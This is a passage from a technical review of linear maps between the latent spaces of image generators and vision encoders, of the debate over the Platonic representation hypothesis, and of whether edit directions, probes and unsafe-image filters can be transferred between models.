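Badrinath and colleagues' random encoder shows how well a decoder does without information about the picture. It cannot show whether the source model's training matters, because even an untrained encoder may pass on a lot of information. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by also stitching untrained classifiers. Most of these hybrids did badly, except some stitched from the earliest untrained layers, whose effect was probably easy to undo. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much of the result comes from unwanted learning in the map.

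Three controls would make the generator results much easier to interpret. Each replaces the source model's code with another description of the same photograph and keeps the target model, fitting method and test pictures the same.

| Replacement for the source code | What it controls for | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Information that a linear map can take directly from the picture | The source model does not make the target code easier to reach |
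| As many principal components as the source code has numbers | The size of the code | A simple linear compression of the photographs is enough |
| Output of the same encoder before training | The encoder's architecture | The source model's training is unnecessary |

Raw pixels are the natural comparison for the flow, since both have 12,288 numbers and neither loses information. Principal components are more useful for the smaller codes. The VAE's 512 numbers, for example, should be compared with each photograph's positions along the 512 directions in which the photographs vary most. This is a demanding comparison because no other linear compression to 512 numbers gives a lower squared error.

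Even untrained encoders may stitch well. If aligned faces varied in only 300 directions, 768 random weighted sums of the pixels would almost certainly determine every face, and a linear map could recover it exactly. Real faces vary in more directions, and encoders are not linear, but the example shows why a good stitch needs to be compared with one from an untrained encoder.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. Each network received pictures through a different frozen vision encoder, so similar encoders could have explained any similarity between the networks. As a control, the researchers also measured the similarity of the encoders' outputs. The prediction networks were usually less alike than their encoders after one epoch but often became more alike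 by the tenth, so they had not simply inherited their similarity from the encoders.

The exception was a network with a convolutional encoder, which stayed dissimilar to those with transformer encoders. Li and colleagues also stitched the prediction networks using small nonlinear networks, a weaker test of similarity than a linear map.

### From similar models to a Platonic representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which is a much broader claim than that two models match. Their main new evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, their representations become more similar in which items are close together and which are far apart. Badrinath and colleagues apply the idea to generators, proposing that more expressive generators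 have more similar latent representations, provided that the representations are meaningful.

Their experiment can't show such a trend because it has only one model of each kind. A flow and a VAE differ in training objective, architecture and code size as well as ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ability. Testing the proposal would require several VAEs, flows and other generators of increasing ability, all trained on the same pictures. To support the proposal, similarity between the families would have to rise with ability.

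All five generators also share training data, so their latent representations might be similar because of how CelebA's photographers, editors and cropping software framed the celebrity faces. Evidence that models converge on reality, and not just on one dataset, would have to include models trained on different collections of pictures.

A linear stitch also tests a different property from the one Huh and colleagues measured, which was mainly mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then calculated the share of entries that matched. An exact linear map can relate two sets of codes that have different nearest neighbours. Suppose three pictures have the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is the first's nearest neighbour. Tripling the first coordinate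 moves the second picture to (3, 0), which makes the third picture the first's nearest neighbour.

Two models can also share nearest neighbours without an exact linear map between them. For example, four pictures might have the codes 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and 0, 1, 10 and 100 in another. Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but any linear map, with or without a constant, that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must send 3 to 3 rather than the required 10. Neither good linear stitching nor shared neighbours therefore guarantees the other.

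*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) gives an example from trained models. A linear autoencoder encodes a picture x as Ex and decodes it as WEx, where E and W are matrices. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ multiplies the codes by V but leaves the output unchanged. In idealised training with infinitely small steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant, so each run keeps some of the stretching from its random starting weights, however much data it uses.

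The researchers trained such autoencoders by gradient descent and compared separate runs. In the limit of unlimited data, a linear map exactly connects the codes of any two perfect solutions. Yet none of 500 pairs met the preset standards for matching neighbours, matching distances or CKA. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. A linear map can therefore stitch two models together perfectly even when they disagree in ways that would count against the Platonic hypothesis.

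Practical networks may learn more similar representations than this theory suggests. When Shi and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on 250,000 pictures without weight decay, all 96 pairs met the standard for matching neighbours, contrary to their prediction.

### The dispute over the original evidence

The evidence from vision and language models has been in dispute since early 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more alike for two purely statistical reasons. Their representations have more dimensions, which raises the scores that measures such as CKA give by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, which rises with the number of pairs.

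Large codes can have a high CKA even when they are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian codes with d numbers each, measured on n items, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 numbers and 1,024 items. Real representations vary in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on the number of neighbours and items, and is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

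To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the similarity each time. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. When the original score was the highest among all pairs of layers, they also took the highest among all pairs after each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, they agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement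 of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

Testing a map on new pictures mostly prevents size from inflating stitching scores, but choosing the best layer or noise level on those same pictures would still inflate them.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The corrected score is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), and the chance level of CKA varies between layers. The layer with the highest chance level may not be the one with the highest score.

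| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A: score and chance level | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.10 |
| Layer B: score and chance level | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.57 and 0.55 |
| Corrected score for the best layer | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Corrected score for layer A alone | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Layer A becomes more similar to the other network as the model grows, but this trend reverses after the correction for the best layer, because the correction subtracts the chance level of layer B.

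Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models. Correcting the best-layer score lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any model family.

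This reply reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't establish it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Although the trend in neighbour overlap remained after the correction for chance, the results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. With Huh and colleagues' procedure, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models were more similar to vision models on both CKA and neighbour overlap. With a simpler normalisation, both trends reversed.

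The overlap also depends on the number of items compared. Koepke and colleagues (2026) reported that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets. Shi and colleagues also found that when they increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap for ten neighbours fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, but the chance level fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%. The overlap was about twice the chance level on the small set and 14 times on the large one. With more pictures, the ten nearest are much closer together, so the measure tests finer distinctions. The overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures.

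### Linear structure as a shared cause

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbours might match when distances do not. They suppose that each item has a short list of attributes that depends only on the item, and that every model represents the item as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. The directions, weights and noise differ between models.

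Items that share many attributes are then close together in every good model, but the exact distances depend on each model's weights. The researchers tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into a small number of active features. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the original representations. Representations of common words also matched better than those of rare words, as one would expect if models learn common words with less noise.

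If two image generators worked this way and used the same weights, a linear map could convert one's codes into the other's perfectly, as long as the source model's code had enough dimensions to keep all the attributes separate. With more attributes than dimensions, some information would overlap. Bangachev and colleagues used 16,384 features in one experiment. If these were independent and equally important, and two models with 1,024 numbers per code arranged them in unrelated ways, the best linear map would explain only about 6% (1,024/16,384) of the variance.

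Linear maps can do much better when a few attributes account for most of the variation, as apparent gender, pose and lighting may in aligned faces. If this is right, a map should preserve common, prominent attributes and lose many rare ones. The 2024 attribute results fit this prediction, but Bangachev and colleagues did not test the latent spaces of image generators.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even when models do share a structure, their similarity cannot show what it represents, because an internal state may vary with many things at once. For example, two generators might share a direction that varies with both smiling and high cheekbones, which often occur together in CelebA. Their agreement would not show whether the direction represents the expression, the shape of the face or a pattern of light on the cheeks. Landau and Keren recommend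 studying how the rest of the network uses the state. They conclude that the existing evidence is compatible with the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is weaker than the strongest version of the Platonic hypothesis.

### Autoencoders trained to match a vision encoder

Developers deliberately make some newer generators' latent spaces resemble an existing representation, which creates a further difficulty. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 autoencoders used for latent diffusion. Some learned only to reconstruct images, while others also learned to match DINO, a family of vision encoders trained without labels.

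| Training | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion, SD3, FLUX and Qwen-Image |
| Reconstruction plus alignment with DINO | VA-VAE, SOFT-VQ, MAE-TOK |
| DINO as the encoder, with a decoder trained for reconstruction | RAE |

Developers have a practical reason not to train autoencoders for reconstruction alone. Such training favours codes that are easy to tell apart, which can leave gaps where the decoder produces unrealistic pictures. Xu and colleagues found that autoencoders with more accurate reconstructions tended to give worse results when a diffusion model generated the codes. The correlation between a standard measure of reconstruction accuracy and the quality of the generated pictures was about −0.8.

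If VA-VAE and SOFT-VQ turn out to have similar latent spaces, an obvious explanation is that both were aligned to the same vision encoder. This shared target could also create a misleading trend. If the aligned autoencoders support better generators, similarity will rise with picture quality even if independently trained models are not converging.

A fair test of convergence would therefore compare autoencoders trained only for reconstruction, preferably on different data. Pairs aligned with DINO would still help check the method. If a measure found no extra similarity between them, it would probably be too insensitive to detect convergence elsewhere.

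## What can interpretability researchers do with such maps?

If a linear map connects two generators, researchers could study one and apply what they learn to the other. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that the map could carry edit directions, unsafe regions and areas of bias from one latent space to any other. An edit direction is a vector that changes one feature of the picture, such as a smile, when added to the latent code. An unsafe region is part of the latent space whose codes decode to pictures that the developer wants to block. Asperti and Tonelli had a similar hope of "porting" disentanglement, the separation of different features into different directions.

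Neither study tested these uses. Both showed that mapped codes can decode to recognisable pictures, and Badrinath and colleagues also showed that some probes usually give the same output on mapped codes. But neither mapped an edit direction from one generator to another and checked whether it made the same edit there.

### Edit directions and probes need different formulas

Suppose a map turns a code a from model A into a code b = Ma + c for model B. If we move the first code by t steps along an edit direction v, the mapped code becomes

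M(a + tv) + c = (Ma + c) + tMv.

The matching direction in model B is therefore Mv, and the constant c has no effect on it.

A linear probe works differently. It answers "yes" when the score w·a exceeds a threshold, where w is the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between "yes" and "no". To calculate the same score from b, we have to undo the map:

w·a = w·M⁻¹(b − c) = (M⁻ᵀw)·(b − c).

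Here M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. The probe's normal vector becomes M⁻ᵀw, and its threshold rises by (M⁻ᵀw)·c.

In this example, M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and there is no constant.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit direction | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe's normal vector | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Code of one face | (1, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Probe's score for that face | −1 | −1 |

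The edit direction and the normal vector are the same in model A but about 37 degrees apart in model B. If M multiplied the first coordinate by 10, they would be 79 degrees apart. They would stay the same only if M were a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform rescaling.

Using (2, 1) as the probe in model B would give the face a score of 2 instead of −1. With a threshold of zero, that changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The opposite mistake, moving a code along (0.5, 1) in model B, is harder to notice. It corresponds to moving the code along (0.25, 1) in model A, so the edit changes the second feature four times as much as the first, instead of changing both equally. The probe's score still rises, so a researcher who checked only the score would think the edit had worked.

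The right formula also depends on how researchers found the vector. One common method subtracts the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling faces to get a vector v. A linear map M sends the average of each group to the average of its mapped codes, so v becomes Mv. InterFaceGAN, an editing method that Asperti and Tonelli describe, instead fits a boundary between the two groups and moves codes along its normal vector w. Moving codes along Mw reproduces the same edit in another model, but the normal vector of the mapped boundary is M⁻ᵀw.

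Carrying a probe from the target model back to the source model needs no inverse. If w is a probe for model B, its score on a mapped code is

w·(Ma + c) = (Mᵀw)·a + w·c,

so Mᵀw is a probe for model A. Badrinath and colleagues did the equivalent of this when they applied each target model's probes to mapped codes. Their high agreement for gender is therefore some evidence that a probe can transfer between generators, but it doesn't show that an edit can.

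### When the map has no inverse

A matrix between latent spaces of different sizes has no inverse. A map from the Split-VAE's 150-dimensional latent space to the basic VAE's 64-dimensional one sends at least 86 independent directions to zero, so an edit along any of them has no effect in the basic VAE.

In the opposite direction, the mapped codes span at most 64 of the Split-VAE's 150 dimensions, so infinitely many probes give the right score on every mapped code but different scores on the Split-VAE's own codes. The pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for an inverse, gives the probe that puts no weight on the remaining dimensions, even though the feature might depend on them.

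A better solution is to fit a second regression from model B to model A. If N is its matrix, the transferred probe is Nᵀw. With least squares, we get exactly the same probe by scoring each training picture with model A's probe and regressing those scores on model B's codes. A researcher who wants to transfer one probe therefore does not need to fit the full matrix, which is mainly useful for transferring many.

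N is not the inverse of M unless the fit is perfect. For example, if both models have one-number codes with variance 1 and each regression explains half of the variance, mapping a code to the other model and back halves its value.

### Rare features can disappear

Ridge regression makes this shrinkage worse for rare features. Suppose an attribute moves the source code by two units along a direction in which nothing else varies. The table shows how much of this shift remains after fitting on 9,000 pictures, compared with a map fitted without a penalty. Badrinath and colleagues used both penalties, among others, for maps from the flow.

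| Share of pictures with the attribute | Remaining with penalty 5,000 | Remaining with penalty 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 15% |
| 10% | 39% | 6% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.7% |

Making the edit stronger fully compensates only if the whole direction shrank by the same factor, which may not happen when it combines common and rare features. For example, if a direction darkens the lighting and adds an unusual hat in equal measure, and these features have the frequencies in the first and last rows, the smaller penalty leaves almost ten times as much darkening as hat. A probe transferred with M⁻ᵀ has the opposite problem, because the inverse multiplies the rare direction by about 15 and magnifies any noise there.

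Average reconstruction error would probably not reveal the loss. Suppose a dangerous feature appears in one picture in 1,000, and a map has a pixel error of 0.010 on ordinary pictures but 0.058 on pictures with the feature. The average error is then 0.01005, only half a percent higher than the error on ordinary pictures. A test set of 100 random pictures has a 90% chance of containing no picture with the feature. Researchers would need a separate test on pictures chosen to contain it.

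Shrinkage also affects the boundary of an unsafe region. Suppose a danger score has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the developer blocks the 2.3% of pictures that score above 2. If a least-squares map predicts the score but explains only half of its variance, just 0.23% of the predictions exceed 2. A filter that applied the same threshold to the predictions would miss at least nine tenths of the pictures it should block. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also block more safe pictures.

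Researchers also can't use a map to find unsafe images in the target model that the source model can't generate. The StyleGAN that Asperti and Tonelli tested failed to reproduce many unusual faces from CelebA, so a search of its latent space would not find the codes for those faces in the Split-VAE. Researchers have to search the target model directly for such images.

### Transferring classifiers between image encoders

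Researchers have tested classifier transfer more thoroughly on image-recognition networks. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each picture by the cosine similarity between its code and the code of each picture in a fixed set, called anchors. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a latent space doesn't change these similarities, so two spaces that differ only in these ways give every picture the same description, and no map has to be fitted. However, an existing decoder or classifier has to be retrained to use these descriptions.

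Maiorca and colleagues removed this requirement by fitting maps directly between the original codes. Besides the autoencoders described earlier, they tested six pretrained image encoders. They trained a linear classifier on one encoder's codes and applied it to codes mapped from another. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
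| Classifier on its own encoder's codes | 95% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Unconverted codes from another encoder | 16% | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| Relative representations | 80% | 30% | 63% | 50% |
| Linear map | 88% | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Linear map with constant | 92% | 68% | 86% | 94% |
| Rotation or reflection | 93% | 71% | 85% | 91% |

Rotations did better than linear maps without a constant term on all four datasets, probably because the researchers fitted the maps on only about as many pictures as each code has numbers, few enough for an unrestricted matrix to overfit. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) combines the two approaches by converting codes to relative representations and then into the target model's coordinates. It also joins text encoders to image classifiers and image encoders to text classifiers.

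These results are good evidence that linear probes can transfer between recognition networks. But the networks had to identify common classes, each with many examples, and the tests didn't require generating images from the mapped codes. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore only weak evidence that rare features or edits would transfer.

### Neurons that generators share with classifiers

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for matching units inside networks instead of mapping whole codes. The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN and passed them through a recognition network. They measured how strongly each unit responded at each position in each picture, then calculated the correlation between every pair of units. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Across three GAN designs and five recognition networks, they typically found about 50 shared concepts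 per dataset, including faces, outlines and the colour red.

The researchers also used the matches to control the GANs. They changed the activation maps of selected units and searched for a latent code that reproduced the change, which let them empty a beer glass or remove food from a plate. They also used the matches for GAN inversion, searching for a code that produced activations similar to the recognition network's on a given photograph. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised StyleGAN-XL's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels.

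The researchers changed the units and observed the effect on the picture, which is better evidence of control than probe agreement. But the method failed on diffusion models, and it could not match two GANs directly because it is hard to make both generate the same picture. Some matches also reflected context. For example, one "tongue" unit responded where a dog's tongue would usually be, although the tongue was not visible.

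Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that newer diffusion models share some neurons with recognition networks. They generated 50,000 pictures with models that need only one denoising step, including versions of Sana and FLUX.2, and compared the models' neurons with those of three families of recognition networks. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Making both networks ten times larger therefore gives three to five times as many shared neurons, but their share of the total falls by a half to two thirds. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

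Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a network's most useful features have their own neurons and its other features are mixed across neurons in ways that differ between networks. If they are right, a rare safety-relevant feature may be among the last to have a matching neuron. A linear map could still find it, because a map can combine many neurons.

### Good translation without matching concepts

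Researchers can also compare models through the features that sparse autoencoders extract, often called concepts. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two goals that earlier methods often treated as one. Translation means that concepts extracted from model A's code are enough to rebuild model B's code for the same picture. Concept consistency means that a picture activates concepts with the same numbers in both models, so if concept 17 means "wheel" in one, it means "wheel" in the other.

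One study trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet codes from three vision encoders: a vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Its scores combine several tests, including whether removing concepts or using them in probes has the expected effect across models.

| Goal added to ordinary sparse-autoencoder training | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
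| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, matching only the overall distributions | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, matching distributions plus 1 in 100 known pairs | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Both, matching distributions plus 1 in 1,000 known pairs | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Training for either translation or concept consistency alone gave poor results on the other. The two goals lead to the same encoders in a purely linear version of the problem, so the difference appears only with more complex methods such as sparse autoencoders. A successful linear map between two generators therefore does not guarantee that sparse autoencoders trained separately on each will produce matching lists of concepts.

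Matching the distributions failed because many rearrangements of the codes produce the same distribution. A few known pairs solved this. That is encouraging for generators with encoders, because any photograph can supply a pair.

Dhimoila and colleagues also tested their alignment scores with human participants. Participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated a concept in one model and chose which of two sets showed the corresponding concept in another. Their odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for concepts with high scores as for those with low scores. The study covered vision encoders and language models, but not the latent spaces of image generators.

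### A colour subspace in FLUX

Colour is the best-documented example of similar directions in current text-to-image systems. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 single-colour pictures with FLUX.1's autoencoder. They averaged each code over all positions and found that three directions accounted for 100% of the variance. One direction runs from dark to light. Hues form a circle in the plane of the other two, with stronger colours further from the centre.

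The codes for single colours lie in a flat three-dimensional space. The three dimensions are unsurprising, since three numbers can describe a colour, but the flatness is more informative because an encoder could have bent the set of colours through many more dimensions.

The researchers then used this structure to control colour. At the ninth of FLUX's 50 generation steps, they shifted the unfinished code towards a target colour. One test used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether objects have the requested colour. Another used 4,080 pictures to compare the exact colours of 20 kinds of object with 51 target colours.

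| Method | Correct colour on GenEval | Average hue error |
|---|---|---|
| No colour specified | 9% | 86° |
| Colour named in the prompt | 79% | 30° |
| Latent shift on the object only | 68% | 14° |
| Latent shift on the whole picture | 72% | 18° |

Shifting the latent was slightly less reliable than prompting at producing the right colour category, but it controlled hue more precisely and preserved the object's outline better. These results show that changing the colour subspace changes the picture, which a probe alone could not establish.

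Pach and colleagues found similar three-dimensional colour structures in the autoencoders of SD3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which fits the shared colour patterns that Santamaria and colleagues reported in October 2026. Pach and colleagues did not transfer a colour direction from one autoencoder to another. There is little practical need to, because eight plain pictures are enough to calibrate FLUX's colour coordinates from scratch. Colour would still be a useful first test of transfer, because researchers can easily check whether a mapped direction is right.

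### Transfer between current text-to-image systems

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that transfers an edit direction, a probe or an unsafe region between the autoencoders of two current text-to-image systems and checks the resulting images.

Fitting the map would be easy in some cases. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains that each position in FLUX's grid of codes corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. SD3 and FLUX.1 both use 16 numbers per position, so a matrix that converts one position at a time would have only 256 weights. One picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would supply 16,384 pairs of codes, although neighbouring pairs would be similar. Such a matrix might be enough to transfer a colour shift. A smile is harder to transfer, because the edit has to change the positions around the mouth and leave the rest alone.

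The closest attempt used more complex maps and had mixed results. *Unified Law for Visual Tasks (The Four Laws of Computer Vision)* (2026) describes small networks that translate between the latent spaces of separately trained VAEs, for example to turn a colour picture into a depth map. The squared error between codes stopped improving, and the researchers had to check the decoded pictures because close codes were not enough to show that the translation had worked. The networks had to convert the picture's content as well as its latent coordinates, so these problems are only weak evidence against a linear map between two ordinary image autoencoders.

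In diffusion models, a direction that works on a finished code may not work on a noisy one. In FLUX, the average differences between wall colours along the main colour axis were about 8.5 times as large at the last step as at step 10, so Pach and colleagues rescaled their shifts for each step. *Steering Fields* (2026), which studies how to prevent unsafe pictures, notes that the best corrective direction may also change as noise becomes a finished image. Edits in h-space also act during several denoising steps. A full transfer might therefore need a separate map for each noise level.

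Several directions can produce the same edit, so comparing a transferred direction with the target model's own direction isn't a reliable test either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) found that, for both "smile" and "anime", the vectors used by two editing methods had a cosine similarity close to zero.

An experiment within single models shows how to measure the effect instead. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and pictures with the same weights. They used 100 pairs of sentences or pictures that differed in one concept to calculate steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal values. They then steered pictures with vectors from text, and text with vectors from pictures. A language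 model judged whether the output had changed as intended.

The researchers divided the transferred vector's success by that of a vector found in the medium being steered. In UniAR, this ratio averaged 84% for pictures and 74% for text when they steered the middle layers. It exceeded 100% for pictures from two other models, which they attribute mainly to weak picture-based vectors, so a high ratio can reflect a poor baseline. Vectors for left and right mostly failed to transfer.

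The vectors needed no map because both kinds of output came from the same network, so these results don't show that directions transfer between separately trained generators. Researchers could still use the same ratio to compare a mapped direction Mv with the target generator's own edit direction, as long as they also reported the absolute success rates. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how often the edit seems to work by chance.
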